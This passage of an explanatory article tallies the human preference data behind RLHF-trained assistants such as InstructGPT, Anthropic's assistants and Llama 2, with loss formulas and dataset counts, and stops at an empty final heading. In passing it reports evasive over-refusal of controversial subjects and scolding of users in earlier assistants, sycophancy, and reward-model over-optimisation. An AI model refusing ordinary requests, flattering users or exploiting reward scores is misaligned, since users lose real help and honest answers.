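# How much human preference data trained the RLHF-era assistants, and how much of their behaviour it determined

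## What is human preference data, and how does it train an assistant?

Human preference data records which answers people prefer. A person reads a prompt (the question or instruction that a user types) and two or more candidate answers, then marks which answer is better. Developers of AI assistants store the prompt, the answers and the choice as one record. They use many thousands of these records to train a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to give answers like the ones people chose. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

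*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, traces the method to 2017 work on simulated robots and Atari games. Researchers then used it to make language models write better summaries, and InstructGPT extended it to almost anything a customer might type. By the summer of 2023, Anthropic's first assistant and Meta's Llama 2 had followed, using variations of the same process. RLHF has since become one of several training stages. The online textbook *RLHF Book Full Text* lists it alongside fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. InstructGPT remains the standard example, and a single prompt is enough to illustrate its training process from start to finish.

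### The base model

InstructGPT began as GPT-3, a base model, which is a language model trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To generate text, a program picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. GPT-3's behaviour is determined by 175 billion numbers called weights. During training, the model processes huge amounts of text, mostly from the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the actual next token gets a higher probability.

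Nothing in this procedure favours answering a question. OpenAI illustrated this with the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3's output, reproduced in lecture slides from Linköping University, was four more requests of the same kind, for explanations of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. This is a sensible prediction, since a line like that on a web page could well belong to a list of exercises. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios in *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), "It's trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage."

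Much larger base models do the same. *RLHF Book Full Text* gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B Base continues the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model correctly answered George W. Bush, but instead of stopping there, it went on to generate text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a gambling law and a note on the calendar for 2009.

### Step one: people write answers

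Suppose the moon prompt reaches OpenAI's labellers, about 40 contractors hired through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. One of them writes the answer she thinks the user wanted, which is called a demonstration. The model then trains on it much as it trained on web pages. The algorithm raises the probability of each token of her answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Developers call this supervised fine-tuning, and the resulting model already answers questions.

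Users of the ordinary GPT-3 seldom typed instructions, presumably because it did not follow them well, so OpenAI's contractors had to write the first prompts as well as the answers. The appendices to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) report that some contractors wrote one instruction together with several worked examples, and that OpenAI made several training prompts from each instruction by choosing different subsets of the examples. The number of demonstrations is therefore larger than the number of distinct tasks. Later prompts came from customers trying out an early InstructGPT on OpenAI's website.

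A demonstration contains a lot of detail, since the model learns to imitate every token in it. But it shows only one acceptable answer, and doesn't indicate which other answers would have been as good or which would have been bad.

### Step two: people rank answers, and a reward model learns from the rankings

The fine-tuned model can give many answers to one prompt because it draws each token at random. OpenAI showed a contractor between four and nine of these answers. Suppose the moon prompt produces four. Answer A tells the child that people flew to the moon in a rocket, walked about and came home. B is similar but uses the word "trajectory". C gives three paragraphs on the Cold War, and D is a request to explain gravity. The contractor ranks them A, B, C, D, from best to worst.

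This ranking contains six comparisons, or judgements that one of two answers is better: A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D and C over D. In general, a ranking of K answers yields K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so nine answers yield 36. The contractor doesn't make each comparison separately, because once she has put A above B and B above C, she has also put A above C. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, meaning that it learned the quirks of those examples at the expense of new ones. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. They also discarded ties.

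*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), whose method InstructGPT adopted, showed people two summaries at a time, so each judgement produced one comparison. A developer can report the same amount of work as one prompt, one ranking or as many as 36 comparisons.

Labellers' verdicts depend on written guidelines as well as on taste. OpenAI told its labellers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness while it was collecting training data, but to do the reverse in the final evaluations. For most comparisons, it collected a verdict from only one contractor because using more would have cost too much, so a label usually reflects one person's reading of the company's instructions.

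A ranking of four answers about the moon is no direct use for a prompt about anything else. To extend it, developers fit a reward model: a second language model that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the score. OpenAI made its reward model from a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion weights, replacing the final layer, which produces token probabilities, with one that produces the score. Nobody tells the reward model what score an answer deserves. The training data hold only choices, so the developers need a rule that connects scores with choices, and they use one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

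P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A to the given prompt, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The probability that a labeller prefers A is 50% when the scores are equal and approaches 100% as A's score rises above B's. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the difference is 1.0, so the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−1)) = 1/1.368, or about 73%.

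The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as it can, follows directly. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the labeller really made:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if she chose B. Training on each choice also changes the gap between the scores, in proportion to the probability the model had given to the other answer. A vote for A widens the gap in proportion to 0.27, and a vote for B narrows it in proportion to 0.73. If labellers choose A in 73% of such cases, these changes cancel and the gap stays at 1.0. Scores therefore have meaning only relative to each other, and the gap between two scores encodes how often people would prefer one answer to the other. For rankings, Ouyang and colleagues average the loss over all the pairs from a prompt, so that a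 prompt with nine answers does not outweigh one with four.

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same 73%. OpenAI was therefore able to shift all the scores equally so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero.

Bradley and Terry's formula is better known for predicting contests between players, and it is not obvious that it should suit answers to prompts. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun and Shen (2024) argue that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, and that models fitted with the formula do this. That is a good defence if the scores are used only to pick the best of several answers, but a weaker one for the next step of RLHF, where the size of the gaps between scores also matters. The formula also gives each answer a single score for all labellers.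 If half of them like short answers and half like long ones, the fitted gap between a short answer and a long one comes out near zero, just as it would if none of them cared about length.

### Step three: the assistant trains against the reward model

For the next stage, OpenAI used a separate set of customer prompts, for which it collected no demonstrations or rankings. The assistant, which starts as a copy of the model from supervised fine-tuning, writes an answer to one of these prompts, and the reward model scores the finished answer. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusts the assistant's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Over the full run, the assistant wrote 256,000 answers to about 31,000 distinct prompts, roughly eight for each. Training used no human judgements of those answers.

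The prompts here might include the moon prompt, or a request no labeller has seen, such as explaining tides to a ten-year-old. The reward model will score the answer to an unseen request using what it learned from other prompts. The rankings affect the assistant's behaviour only through the reward model's scores.

This creates a risk. The reward model learned mostly from answers of the kind that the fine-tuned model writes. On text of a very different kind its scores may be high for no good reason, and an algorithm that searches for high scores will tend to find such text. Researchers call this over-optimisation. To limit it, developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting point. In the form that Stiennon and colleagues give, the full reward is:

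R = r(answer) − β × log(p_now / p_start)

p_now is the probability that the assistant in its current state would write this answer, p_start is the probability that the model from step one would have written it, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from that model. The logarithm, averaged over the assistant's answers, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another, so the term is usually called the KL penalty. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty is meant to keep the assistant from collapsing into a single type of answer and to keep its answers close to those the reward model was trained on.

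Suppose the starting model can write only answers A and B, each half of the time, with scores of 1.2 and 0.2 as before. Without a penalty, the model would earn the highest reward by always writing A. With β at 0.5 (a value chosen for the arithmetic), the best policy writes A about 88% of the time, because beyond that point the penalty grows faster than the average score. In general, the ideal policy gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by e^(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Doubling every score would change this result, so the size of the scores matters as well as their order. An answer that the starting model would never write keeps a probability of zero however high it scores. A real training run only approximates this ideal, but the formula shows how much the starting model still matters at the end of RLHF.

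OpenAI used a second way to keep the assistant close to the model it started from. In early runs, reinforcement learning made the model worse at some academic tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. To counter this, OpenAI mixed in more of GPT-3's original training text, with eight pieces of it for every answer the assistant wrote. OpenAI gave the name InstructGPT to the model trained on this mixture, so InstructGPT was still learning to predict ordinary text during the last step of its training.

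Developers can repeat the process by having labellers rank the new assistant's answers and fitting a new reward model to those rankings. Ouyang and colleagues did a little of this, but most of their comparisons used answers from the supervised models.

Given the moon prompt, InstructGPT replied that people went to the moon, took pictures and sent them back to earth for everyone to see. On prompts from customers who had contributed no training data, labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time.

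### What the labels had to cover

Asking how much of this improvement the labels can explain requires two terms. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so a comparison between two answers can provide at most one bit. Behaviour space is every prompt a model might receive, together with every answer it might give to each. InstructGPT's labellers ranked answers to tens of thousands of prompts, but customers could type anything. If the labels were few, what determined the model's behaviour on all the other prompts?

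## How many comparisons did the developers report?

For InstructGPT, OpenAI trained its reward model on human rankings of answers to 33,207 prompts. Anthropic collected about 162,000 comparisons for its first assistant, and Meta collected 1,418,091 for Llama 2. OpenAI counted prompts, whereas Meta counted pairs of answers, so the 43-fold difference between their figures overstates how much more data Meta had. If OpenAI had counted pairs too, Meta's total would be between 1.2 and 7 times as large as OpenAI's.

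### Summaries and web answers, 2019 to 2021

OpenAI had collected tens of thousands of comparisons before InstructGPT. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used 5,000 comparisons to train language models to continue a text in a cheerful or physically descriptive style, with good results, and 60,000 to train them to summarise. The summarisation models copied whole sentences from the original text, and the researchers suspected that the models were exploiting simple rules of thumb the labellers relied on.

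A year later, Stiennon and colleagues returned to summarisation and collected 64,832 comparisons, hardly more than the earlier total, but they supervised the labellers much more closely. They recruited through Upwork and two labelling services, Scale and Lionbridge, paid by the hour, and kept only people who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough in training. Labellers first read the summaries without the original post and wrote down what they took them to mean. They then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. Of the 21 labellers who answered a survey, 45% were American and 30% Filipino, and most had a university degree.

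This total built up in stages. The label counts that Stiennon and colleagues give add up to 10,790 for the first reward model, 41,914 for the second, 47,145 for the third and about 64,700 for the last. Each new reward model trained on all the labels collected so far, so many of the comparisons used for the last one involved summaries by older and weaker models. Nearly half of the labels added for the last reward model were comparisons between two summaries by the same RLHF-trained model.

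*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) analyses all the data that Stiennon and colleagues released and, after dropping some unusable pairs, counts 92,842 comparisons in the training files and 84,625 in the validation files. The training files include a batch that Stiennon and colleagues did not list as training data for their reward models, and the validation files contain mainly comparisons they used for evaluation. The project's total is therefore about 65,000 or about 177,000 comparisons, depending on whether one counts only those used to train the models or also those used to test them.

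*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of GPT-3 that searches the web and cites what it finds. The developers collected 21,548 comparisons, using about 16,000 to train the final reward models and the rest for evaluation. They also collected 6,209 demonstrations, in which people answered questions using the same text-based browser as the model. Nearly all the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum for simple explanations.

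A WebGPT comparison took about ten minutes on average, because the contractor had to read two answers with their references and sometimes mark how well the references supported each claim. At that rate, the full set took about 3,600 hours. For training, Nakano and colleagues kept only the final verdict (A better, B better or equally good), merging "much better" with "better". Using the other ratings and annotations did not make the reward model significantly more accurate.

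The contractors were 10 people from Upwork and 46 from Surge AI, a data-labelling company. Most had at least an undergraduate degree. The five busiest supplied about half of the data, so even tens of thousands of judgements can come largely from a few people. This also happened at Anthropic.

### InstructGPT's 33,000 rankings

Ouyang and colleagues report three round numbers for InstructGPT: 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000. All three count prompts, but the human work behind each prompt differs. The appendix to their paper gives the exact figures:

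| Used for | Human work per prompt | Prompts by labellers | Prompts by customers | Training total | Held back for validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | One written answer | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | 1,653 |
| Reward model | One ranking of 4 to 9 answers | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | 17,887 |
| Reinforcement learning | None | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | 16,185 |

Labellers wrote 89% of the prompts for the demonstrations, whereas customers wrote 80% of the prompts for the rankings. The rankings therefore reflect real customer requests more closely than the demonstrations, which rely mostly on what contractors thought people might ask for. OpenAI took at most 200 prompts from any one user. Customers in the reward model's training set supplied an average of 5.35 prompts each, which suggests that about 5,000 customers contributed. A language detector classified about 96% of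 all the prompts as English, and OpenAI thought the true share was probably 99% or more.

Ouyang and colleagues do not give a total for the pairs of answers in their rankings, but with 6 pairs in a ranking of four answers and 36 in a ranking of nine, the limits are:

33,207 × 6 = 199,242

33,207 × 36 = 1,195,452

If rankings of every length from four to nine had been equally common, the average ranking would contain 19.3 pairs and the total would be about 642,000. Ouyang and colleagues say only that the pairs outnumber the prompts by an order of magnitude, which fits a total in the hundreds of thousands. The reward model was trained on somewhat fewer pairs than any such calculation suggests, because Ouyang and colleagues discarded ties.

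A set of 642,000 pairs taken from rankings carries much less information than 642,000 separate comparisons. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, but 28 of them follow from the eight pairs of neighbours (first over second, second over third and so on). InstructGPT's rankings contain between about 100,000 and 266,000 pairs of neighbours. The pairs also reuse the same texts, since each of the nine answers appears in eight pairs.

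This repetition explains why the reward model overfitted when the pairs were shuffled. A single pass could update its weights on the same answer up to eight times, which had much the same effect as several passes over a smaller dataset. Keeping each prompt's pairs together also made training faster, because the reward model had to process each answer only once.

The choice of labellers mattered more here than it had for summaries, because customers' prompts could cover almost any subject, including sensitive ones. OpenAI tested how often candidates agreed with its researchers on which texts were sensitive and how to rank answers, and how well they answered sensitive prompts themselves. It looked for about 75% agreement on both judgements and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the answers. It also asked candidates which cultural groups and topics they knew well enough to recognise offensive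 speech about them, and made the final selection by judgement. Nineteen of the roughly 40 contractors answered a survey. Three quarters of the respondents were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia.

Labellers ranked answers to about 51,000 prompts, including those held back for validation. If 40 people had split the work evenly, each would have produced nearly 1,300 rankings, in addition to the demonstrations and the final evaluations.

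### Anthropic's 162,000 comparisons

Anthropic gathered its preference data by asking people to chat with a language model about any task that could be done in text (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). At each turn the model offered two replies, and the person picked one and continued from it. Each choice produced one comparison, and a typical conversation produced about four.

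The task had two versions. In the helpfulness version, people asked the model for help and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the red-teaming version, they tried to get the model to do something harmful, such as help plan a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply. Red-teaming labels therefore have to be reversed before they can be used to teach a model what to do.

The comparisons came in three sets, each involving better models than the last:

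| Model in the conversations | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Language model trained to imitate a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, before any RLHF | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The same model, with an early reward model choosing the best of several replies (usually 16) | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| A series of RLHF-trained models, updated about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |
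| Total | 118,000 | 44,000 |

Bai and colleagues trained only their final assistants on all three sets, which total 162,000 comparisons. They ran most of their experiments on the first two sets, which contain 140,000 comparisons, while they were still collecting the third. Almost all the judgements about harm involve Anthropic's earliest model, so people hardly ever judged how the improved models responded to an attack.

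Anthropic's comparisons overlap less than the pairs in InstructGPT's rankings, because each turn brings two new replies. They are still not fully independent, since the 162,000 comparisons came from roughly 40,000 conversations, and all the comparisons in a conversation share a topic, a person and the earlier turns.

Bai and colleagues recruited mainly on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, inviting US-based workers with the site's "master" qualification. Early on, they found that about 20 workers were producing some 80% of the data. They read these workers' conversations, assessing them for sophistication and variety, and chose which workers to keep for the rest of the project. They also hired through Upwork, but Mechanical Turk workers were much faster and supplied about 80% of the data.

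OpenAI had tested its labellers for agreement with its researchers. Anthropic did not, and it let workers decide what counted as helpful or harmful. Bai and colleagues hoped that a larger, more varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked one. Anthropic's labellers agreed with its researchers less often than OpenAI's did, which reflects this difference in approach.

The total also leaves out some choices that workers made. They could rate how strongly they preferred a reply, and Bai and colleagues discarded every comparison with the weakest rating. They weighted the remaining comparisons equally, regardless of how strong the preference was.

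### Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons

Meta's *Llama 2* paper (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports 1,418,091 comparisons, nearly nine times Anthropic's total. An annotator wrote a prompt, read two answers from different versions of the model, and chose one. Meta used pairs instead of longer rankings mainly to get a wider variety of prompts. OpenAI made the opposite choice and got more judgements from each prompt.

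The annotators also said whether their choice was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. Meta used these ratings in training. For its helpfulness and safety reward models it added a margin to the loss, so that the chosen answer had to outscore the rejected one by more when the annotator had seen a big difference:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

Here m is the margin, which is larger for "significantly better" than for "slightly better". A gap of 1.0 between the scores gives a loss of 0.31 if m is zero, as in the InstructGPT example. If m is, say, 1, the same gap gives a loss of 0.69, so training pushes the scores further apart. Touvron and colleagues found that adding the margin made the helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on pairs of clearly different answers.

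Meta, like Anthropic, collected judgements on helpfulness and safety separately. For safety, annotators tried to write prompts that would draw out a dangerous answer. They then chose between two answers and labelled each as safe or unsafe. Both answers were safe in 47% of the resulting comparisons and both were unsafe in 35%. In the other 18%, the annotator preferred a safe answer to an unsafe one. Touvron and colleagues excluded all comparisons in which an annotator preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because they believed people would also find safer answers better.

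Meta collected the comparisons in weekly batches and used them to train better reward models and then better assistants, in five successive versions. It collected fresh comparisons on the latest assistant before training the next, because a reward model trained only on answers from older versions soon becomes less accurate on new ones. Part of the 1.4 million therefore went into keeping the reward model up to date. Meta also held back 1,000 comparisons from each batch as a test set.

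Meta first trained Llama 2 on demonstrations. It began with public collections of instructions and answers, but got better results after replacing millions of these examples with a smaller set from its own vendors. It stopped at 27,540 demonstrations, about twice OpenAI's number. Touvron and colleagues then compared 180 human-written answers with answers from the model trained on the demonstrations, and found that the model's were often just as good. They concluded that annotators would be more useful making comparisons, which helps to explain why Llama 2 has about 50 comparisons for every demonstration.

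### The counts side by side

| Project | Year | Human judgements reported | Demonstrations | Who judged | How they judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | 2019 | 5,000 comparisons for style; 60,000 for summaries | | Human labellers | While the model was training |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 2020 | 64,832 comparisons | Existing Reddit summaries | Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge | Pairs of summaries, in large batches |
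| Nakano and colleagues | 2021 | 21,548 comparisons, about 16,000 of them for training | 6,209 | 56 contractors from Upwork and Surge AI | Pairs of answers with references |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 2022 | 33,207 rankings for training (about 199,000 to 1,195,000 pairs) | 12,725 | About 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI | Rankings of 4 to 9 answers |
| Bai and colleagues | 2022 | About 162,000 comparisons | None | Mostly US workers on Mechanical Turk; some from Upwork | Two replies at each turn of a conversation |
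| Touvron and colleagues | 2023 | 1,418,091 comparisons | 27,540 | Annotators from outside vendors | Two answers to the annotator's own prompt, in weekly batches |

The number of separate judgements changed surprisingly little between 2019 and 2022, although OpenAI enormously widened the range of tasks. Its 60,000 comparisons in 2019 covered only summaries, while InstructGPT's 33,207 rankings had to cover almost everything customers asked for. Each ranking did, however, yield several pairwise comparisons. The big increase came with Llama 2, and its size depends on the unit. Meta's 1,418,091 comparisons are 43 times the number of InstructGPT's rankings, but only 1.2 to 7 times the number of pairs those rankings could have produced.

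For most purposes, rankings are a safer unit than pairwise comparisons for InstructGPT, because its reward model was trained on only 33,207 different prompts. That figure is the better measure of how many situations the labels covered. The number of judgements the labellers made is larger, but well below the maximum number of pairs the rankings could yield, because many of those pairs follow from the others.

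### Comparisons that the headline counts leave out

Meta's 1,418,091 comparisons were only about half of those that Touvron and colleagues had available. They started with public preference data while their own collection was under way and kept it in the mixture afterwards, because it did no visible harm and might make the reward model harder to fool. Their list of outside data contains:

| Outside dataset | Comparisons |
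|---|---|
| StackExchange, from a network of question-and-answer sites | 1,038,480 |
| OpenAI's summaries | 176,625 |
| Anthropic's helpfulness data | 122,387 |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 74,882 |
| Anthropic's harmlessness data | 43,966 |
| Synthetic GPT-J | 33,139 |
| WebGPT | 13,333 |

The outside comparisons add up to 1,502,812, which brings the total with Meta's own data to 2,920,903. Touvron and colleagues report a slightly smaller total, 2,919,326. The helpfulness reward model trained on all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons, plus samples from its safety comparisons and the public data. The safety reward model trained on all of Meta's safety comparisons and Anthropic's harmlessness data, plus helpfulness data that made up about a tenth of the mixture. The outside comparisons could therefore have had less influence than Meta's own, even though there were more of them.

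The list also helps check the other developers' counts. Its two Anthropic entries are close to the 118,000 and 44,000 Bai and colleagues reported. The figure for OpenAI's summaries is nearly three times the 64,832 Stiennon and colleagues gave. But it almost matches the combined training and validation files in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, so Meta probably counted the evaluation comparisons as well. WebGPT's entry is 8,000 lower than the number Nakano and colleagues collected. Ties may account for some of the difference, since WebGPT's labellers could call two answers equally good, but Meta's training method required a winner and a loser.

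Adding the developers' totals would count some judgements twice, because Meta reused the earlier data. It would also mix very different kinds of judgement. Meta's annotators compared answers averaging 234 tokens, in conversations averaging almost four turns. The summaries averaged 35 tokens, and labellers compared them just after reading a post of several hundred tokens.

Anthropic's 162,000 also excludes the comparisons used in preference model pre-training, an extra stage in which its reward models trained on comparisons from other sources before they trained on the workers' comparisons. Bai and colleagues took the procedure from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), which tested it with pairs in which people wrote both texts and with pairs in which a person wrote one and a model wrote the other. By the time Anthropic used the 162,000 comparisons to adapt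 the reward models to its own assistant, the models had already been trained to tell better text from worse.

The assistant also learned from judgements that nobody counted. Anthropic trained a base model to behave as if it always had a long prompt containing examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, and used no demonstrations by hired writers. Half of the text for this training came from StackExchange, with each question presented as the user's message and a top-rated answer as the assistant's reply. Votes by the site's users therefore helped select the model's training text before Anthropic's workers compared any replies.

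### How open the developers were about their data

Touvron and colleagues complained in 2023 that closed products such as ChatGPT, Bard and Claude were heavily fine-tuned on human preferences, in a step that was often neither transparent nor easy to reproduce. The published counts partly support this complaint. Ouyang and colleagues give the exact number of prompts but only a rough number of pairs, while Bai and colleagues mention a preliminary stage of comparisons but leave it out of their totals.

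Bai and colleagues had made a similar complaint a year earlier. They published their helpfulness comparisons and wrote that other researchers seldom published theirs, but should. Companies could cite privacy as a reason not to publish if their preference data came from customers. Bai and colleagues thought developers should avoid this problem by keeping preference data separate from commercial data, so that they could share it openly. InstructGPT's rankings would have been hard to separate, since four in five of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and OpenAI had to remove personal information from them before training.

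## How large are the open preference datasets, and who labelled them?

The largest collection of preference data built from public sources contains 40 million pairs of answers, and people judged fewer than 3% of them. The sets that paid annotators labelled are far smaller: Anthropic's has about 166,000 comparisons and NVIDIA's most recent has about 40,000. These public sets matter because few researchers collect their own, so the same few appear in many studies, as Shen, Sharma and Qin point out in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024).

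### Paid and volunteer annotators

Anthropic released its comparisons in April 2022 as HH-RLHF, where HH stands for helpful and harmless. The copy that Meta used for Llama 2 contained 166,000 comparisons. Researchers still use the dataset. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), a study of how to make reward models less biased and easier to interpret, relies on it.

OpenAssistant followed in April 2023. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) presents it as an effort to democratise alignment research. Volunteers wrote the competing answers and judged them, in several languages. In HH-RLHF, models wrote the answers, and everything is in English.

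Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) criticise both sets in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They think the developers checked the labels too loosely and that the prompts are too simple for current models. They were introducing a rival dataset, but it is hard to dispute their complaint that HH-RLHF's answers come from a few models that were weak by 2025 standards.

HelpSteer3-Preference, which NVIDIA released in March 2025, has 40,476 pairs, more than four times as many as its predecessor, HelpSteer2-Preference (9,125 pairs, October 2024). General requests make up 46% of it, programming 22%, prompts in 13 languages other than English 20%, and science and mathematics 12%. The prompts came from two collections of conversations between the public and chatbots, and 17 language models wrote the answers. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions labelled the data. Those judging science questions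 needed a relevant degree, and those judging code needed experience as software engineers. Annotators could search the web but not consult a language model.

Three to five annotators independently compared each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. Wang and colleagues kept the three scores that agreed best, discarded the pair if those scores were more than two points apart, and rounded their average. For example, scores of 2, 2, 3 and −1 would become a label of 2 after the −1 was dropped. The 40,476 labels therefore summarise about 121,000 human judgements, not far short of the number in Anthropic's set. Wang and colleagues measured agreement after removing the dissenting scores, so the annotators appear to have agreed more than they did.

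Other developers have also paid for several judgements per pair. MultiPref, which *ResponseRank* (2025) uses to study how strongly people prefer one answer to another, has 10,461 pairs of answers to 5,323 prompts. Each pair has four judgements, two by people with a graduate degree in the subject and two by ordinary crowdworkers.

PRISM (2024) and Community Alignment (2025) instead draw on users recruited from diverse societies and cultures, each of whom judged answers to their own prompts. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) trains on both sets and explains how their labels differ. PRISM's users scored every answer from 1 to 100, so four answers with different scores yield six ordered pairs and some indication of how large each preference is. Community Alignment's users only picked the best of four answers, which yields three pairs because the other three aren't ranked against each other.

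Whether people should judge answers to their own prompts is an open question. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of the online RLHF textbook, Lambert links this question to sycophancy, assistants' tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily. HelpSteer3's annotators judged answers to other people's prompts, so they had less reason to reward flattery.

### Users and voters

Stanford Human Preferences (2022) uses Reddit votes to label 385,000 pairs of comments. As *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes, the comments in each pair reply to the same post, in one of 18 forums on subjects from cooking to the law. People wrote both comments. Older comments have had longer to collect votes, so the developers count a comment as preferred only if it appeared later than the other and still scored higher. Each label pools the opinions of many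 readers, who had no instructions about what to reward.

Meta included some of these pairs in Llama 2's training data. Together with the StackExchange pairs, they made up roughly three quarters of the comparisons Meta took from outside sources.

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where visitors compare two models' answers and can declare a tie. PPE, a test of reward models from October 2024, includes 16,000 pairs judged by Arena's visitors, according to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Shen and colleagues also trained reward models on a set of Arena votes. In 2026, about eight months after Arena began selling model comparisons to companies, its revenue reached a rate of about $100 million a year, according to Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies the textbook.

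### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which Anthropic published within months of HH-RLHF, kept human comparisons for helpfulness but took all its harmlessness comparisons from a language model, which chose between answers by applying written principles. It used 135,296 comparisons from people and 182,831 from the model (57% of the total).

Anthropic had several reasons for the change. *Claude's Constitution* explains that reviewing even a sample of a model's answers takes a lot of time and money. The workers had also rewarded evasive replies, so the earlier assistant often refused to discuss controversial subjects. Finally, a page of principles is easier to understand than tens of thousands of labels, which nobody can read and summarise.

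Anthropic started with an assistant trained only on human helpfulness labels, which will therefore often help with harmful requests. Suppose a user asks it how to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and it recommends an app. Anthropic adds an instruction to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in the reply, and the assistant writes a critique saying that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. Anthropic then asks it to rewrite the reply, and this time it advises against hacking. Anthropic collected four revisions for each harmful prompt, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time. It then trained a base model on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful answers so that the model would stay useful.

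The second stage is RLHF with another language model, usually a base model, as the judge instead of people. The newly trained model writes two answers, A and B, to each harmful prompt. The judge receives the prompt, both answers and one of 16 principles for comparing them. One principle is to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The judge's input ends where the letter of the better answer should come, and the judge assigns a probability to each letter.

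Anthropic kept these probabilities instead of recording only the likelier letter. If q is the judge's probability for A, the loss for the reward model becomes:

loss = −q log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − (1 − q) log σ(r(B) − r(A))

When a human chooses A, q = 1 and the loss is the one used for InstructGPT. When q = 0.7, the loss is smallest when A scores about 0.85 above B, so training stops widening the gap there. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues found that these graded labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. They also tried having the judge write out its reasoning before answering. This pushed its probabilities close to 0% or 100%, and they got the best results by limiting them to between 40% and 60%.

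The reward model was trained on both the human and AI comparisons, and the usual reinforcement learning followed. Crowdworkers compared the resulting assistant with one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and found the new assistant less harmful at a given level of helpfulness.

A difference in instructions complicates this comparison between human and AI judges. Anthropic told the crowdworkers in this test to favour answers that explained a refusal over evasive ones, but it had not told the Workers behind the older harmlessness labels to do so. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that training on the older labels had probably made the rival assistant evasive. New human labels collected under the later instruction might have narrowed the gap. After too much training with the AI labels, the other assistant scolded users or told them that they were "valid, valued,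 and cared for" in reply to most hostile prompts.

### The human part of AI feedback

People still shaped the AI judge's verdicts, first through the principles it applied. There were 16 principles for 182,831 comparisons, or about 11,400 comparisons per principle on average, so rewording one could change thousands of labels. When the assistant became too accusatory, Anthropic's researchers rewrote some of the principles to discourage such answers, and its behaviour seemed to improve. They also wrote worked examples for the judge to read before each question.

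Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts, and a language model given some examples wrote the other 140,335. Anthropic added nearly a million more model-written prompts for reinforcement learning, so people had written only about 14% of the 1.28 million prompts used in that stage.

The judge's own training probably contributes the most human information, and it is the hardest part to measure. A base model can guess what a wise and polite person would say only because it has read so much human writing. Human labels also contributed, because the assistant that wrote the original answers, critiques and revisions had learned to be helpful from human comparisons. Anthropic used the same assistant as the judge in the version with reasoning.

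Before relying on AI judgments, Anthropic tested language models on 438 pairs of answers that its researchers had ranked for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Larger models did better, especially when they reasoned before choosing. The trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters would match reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

### Sets labelled by GPT-4, or by nobody

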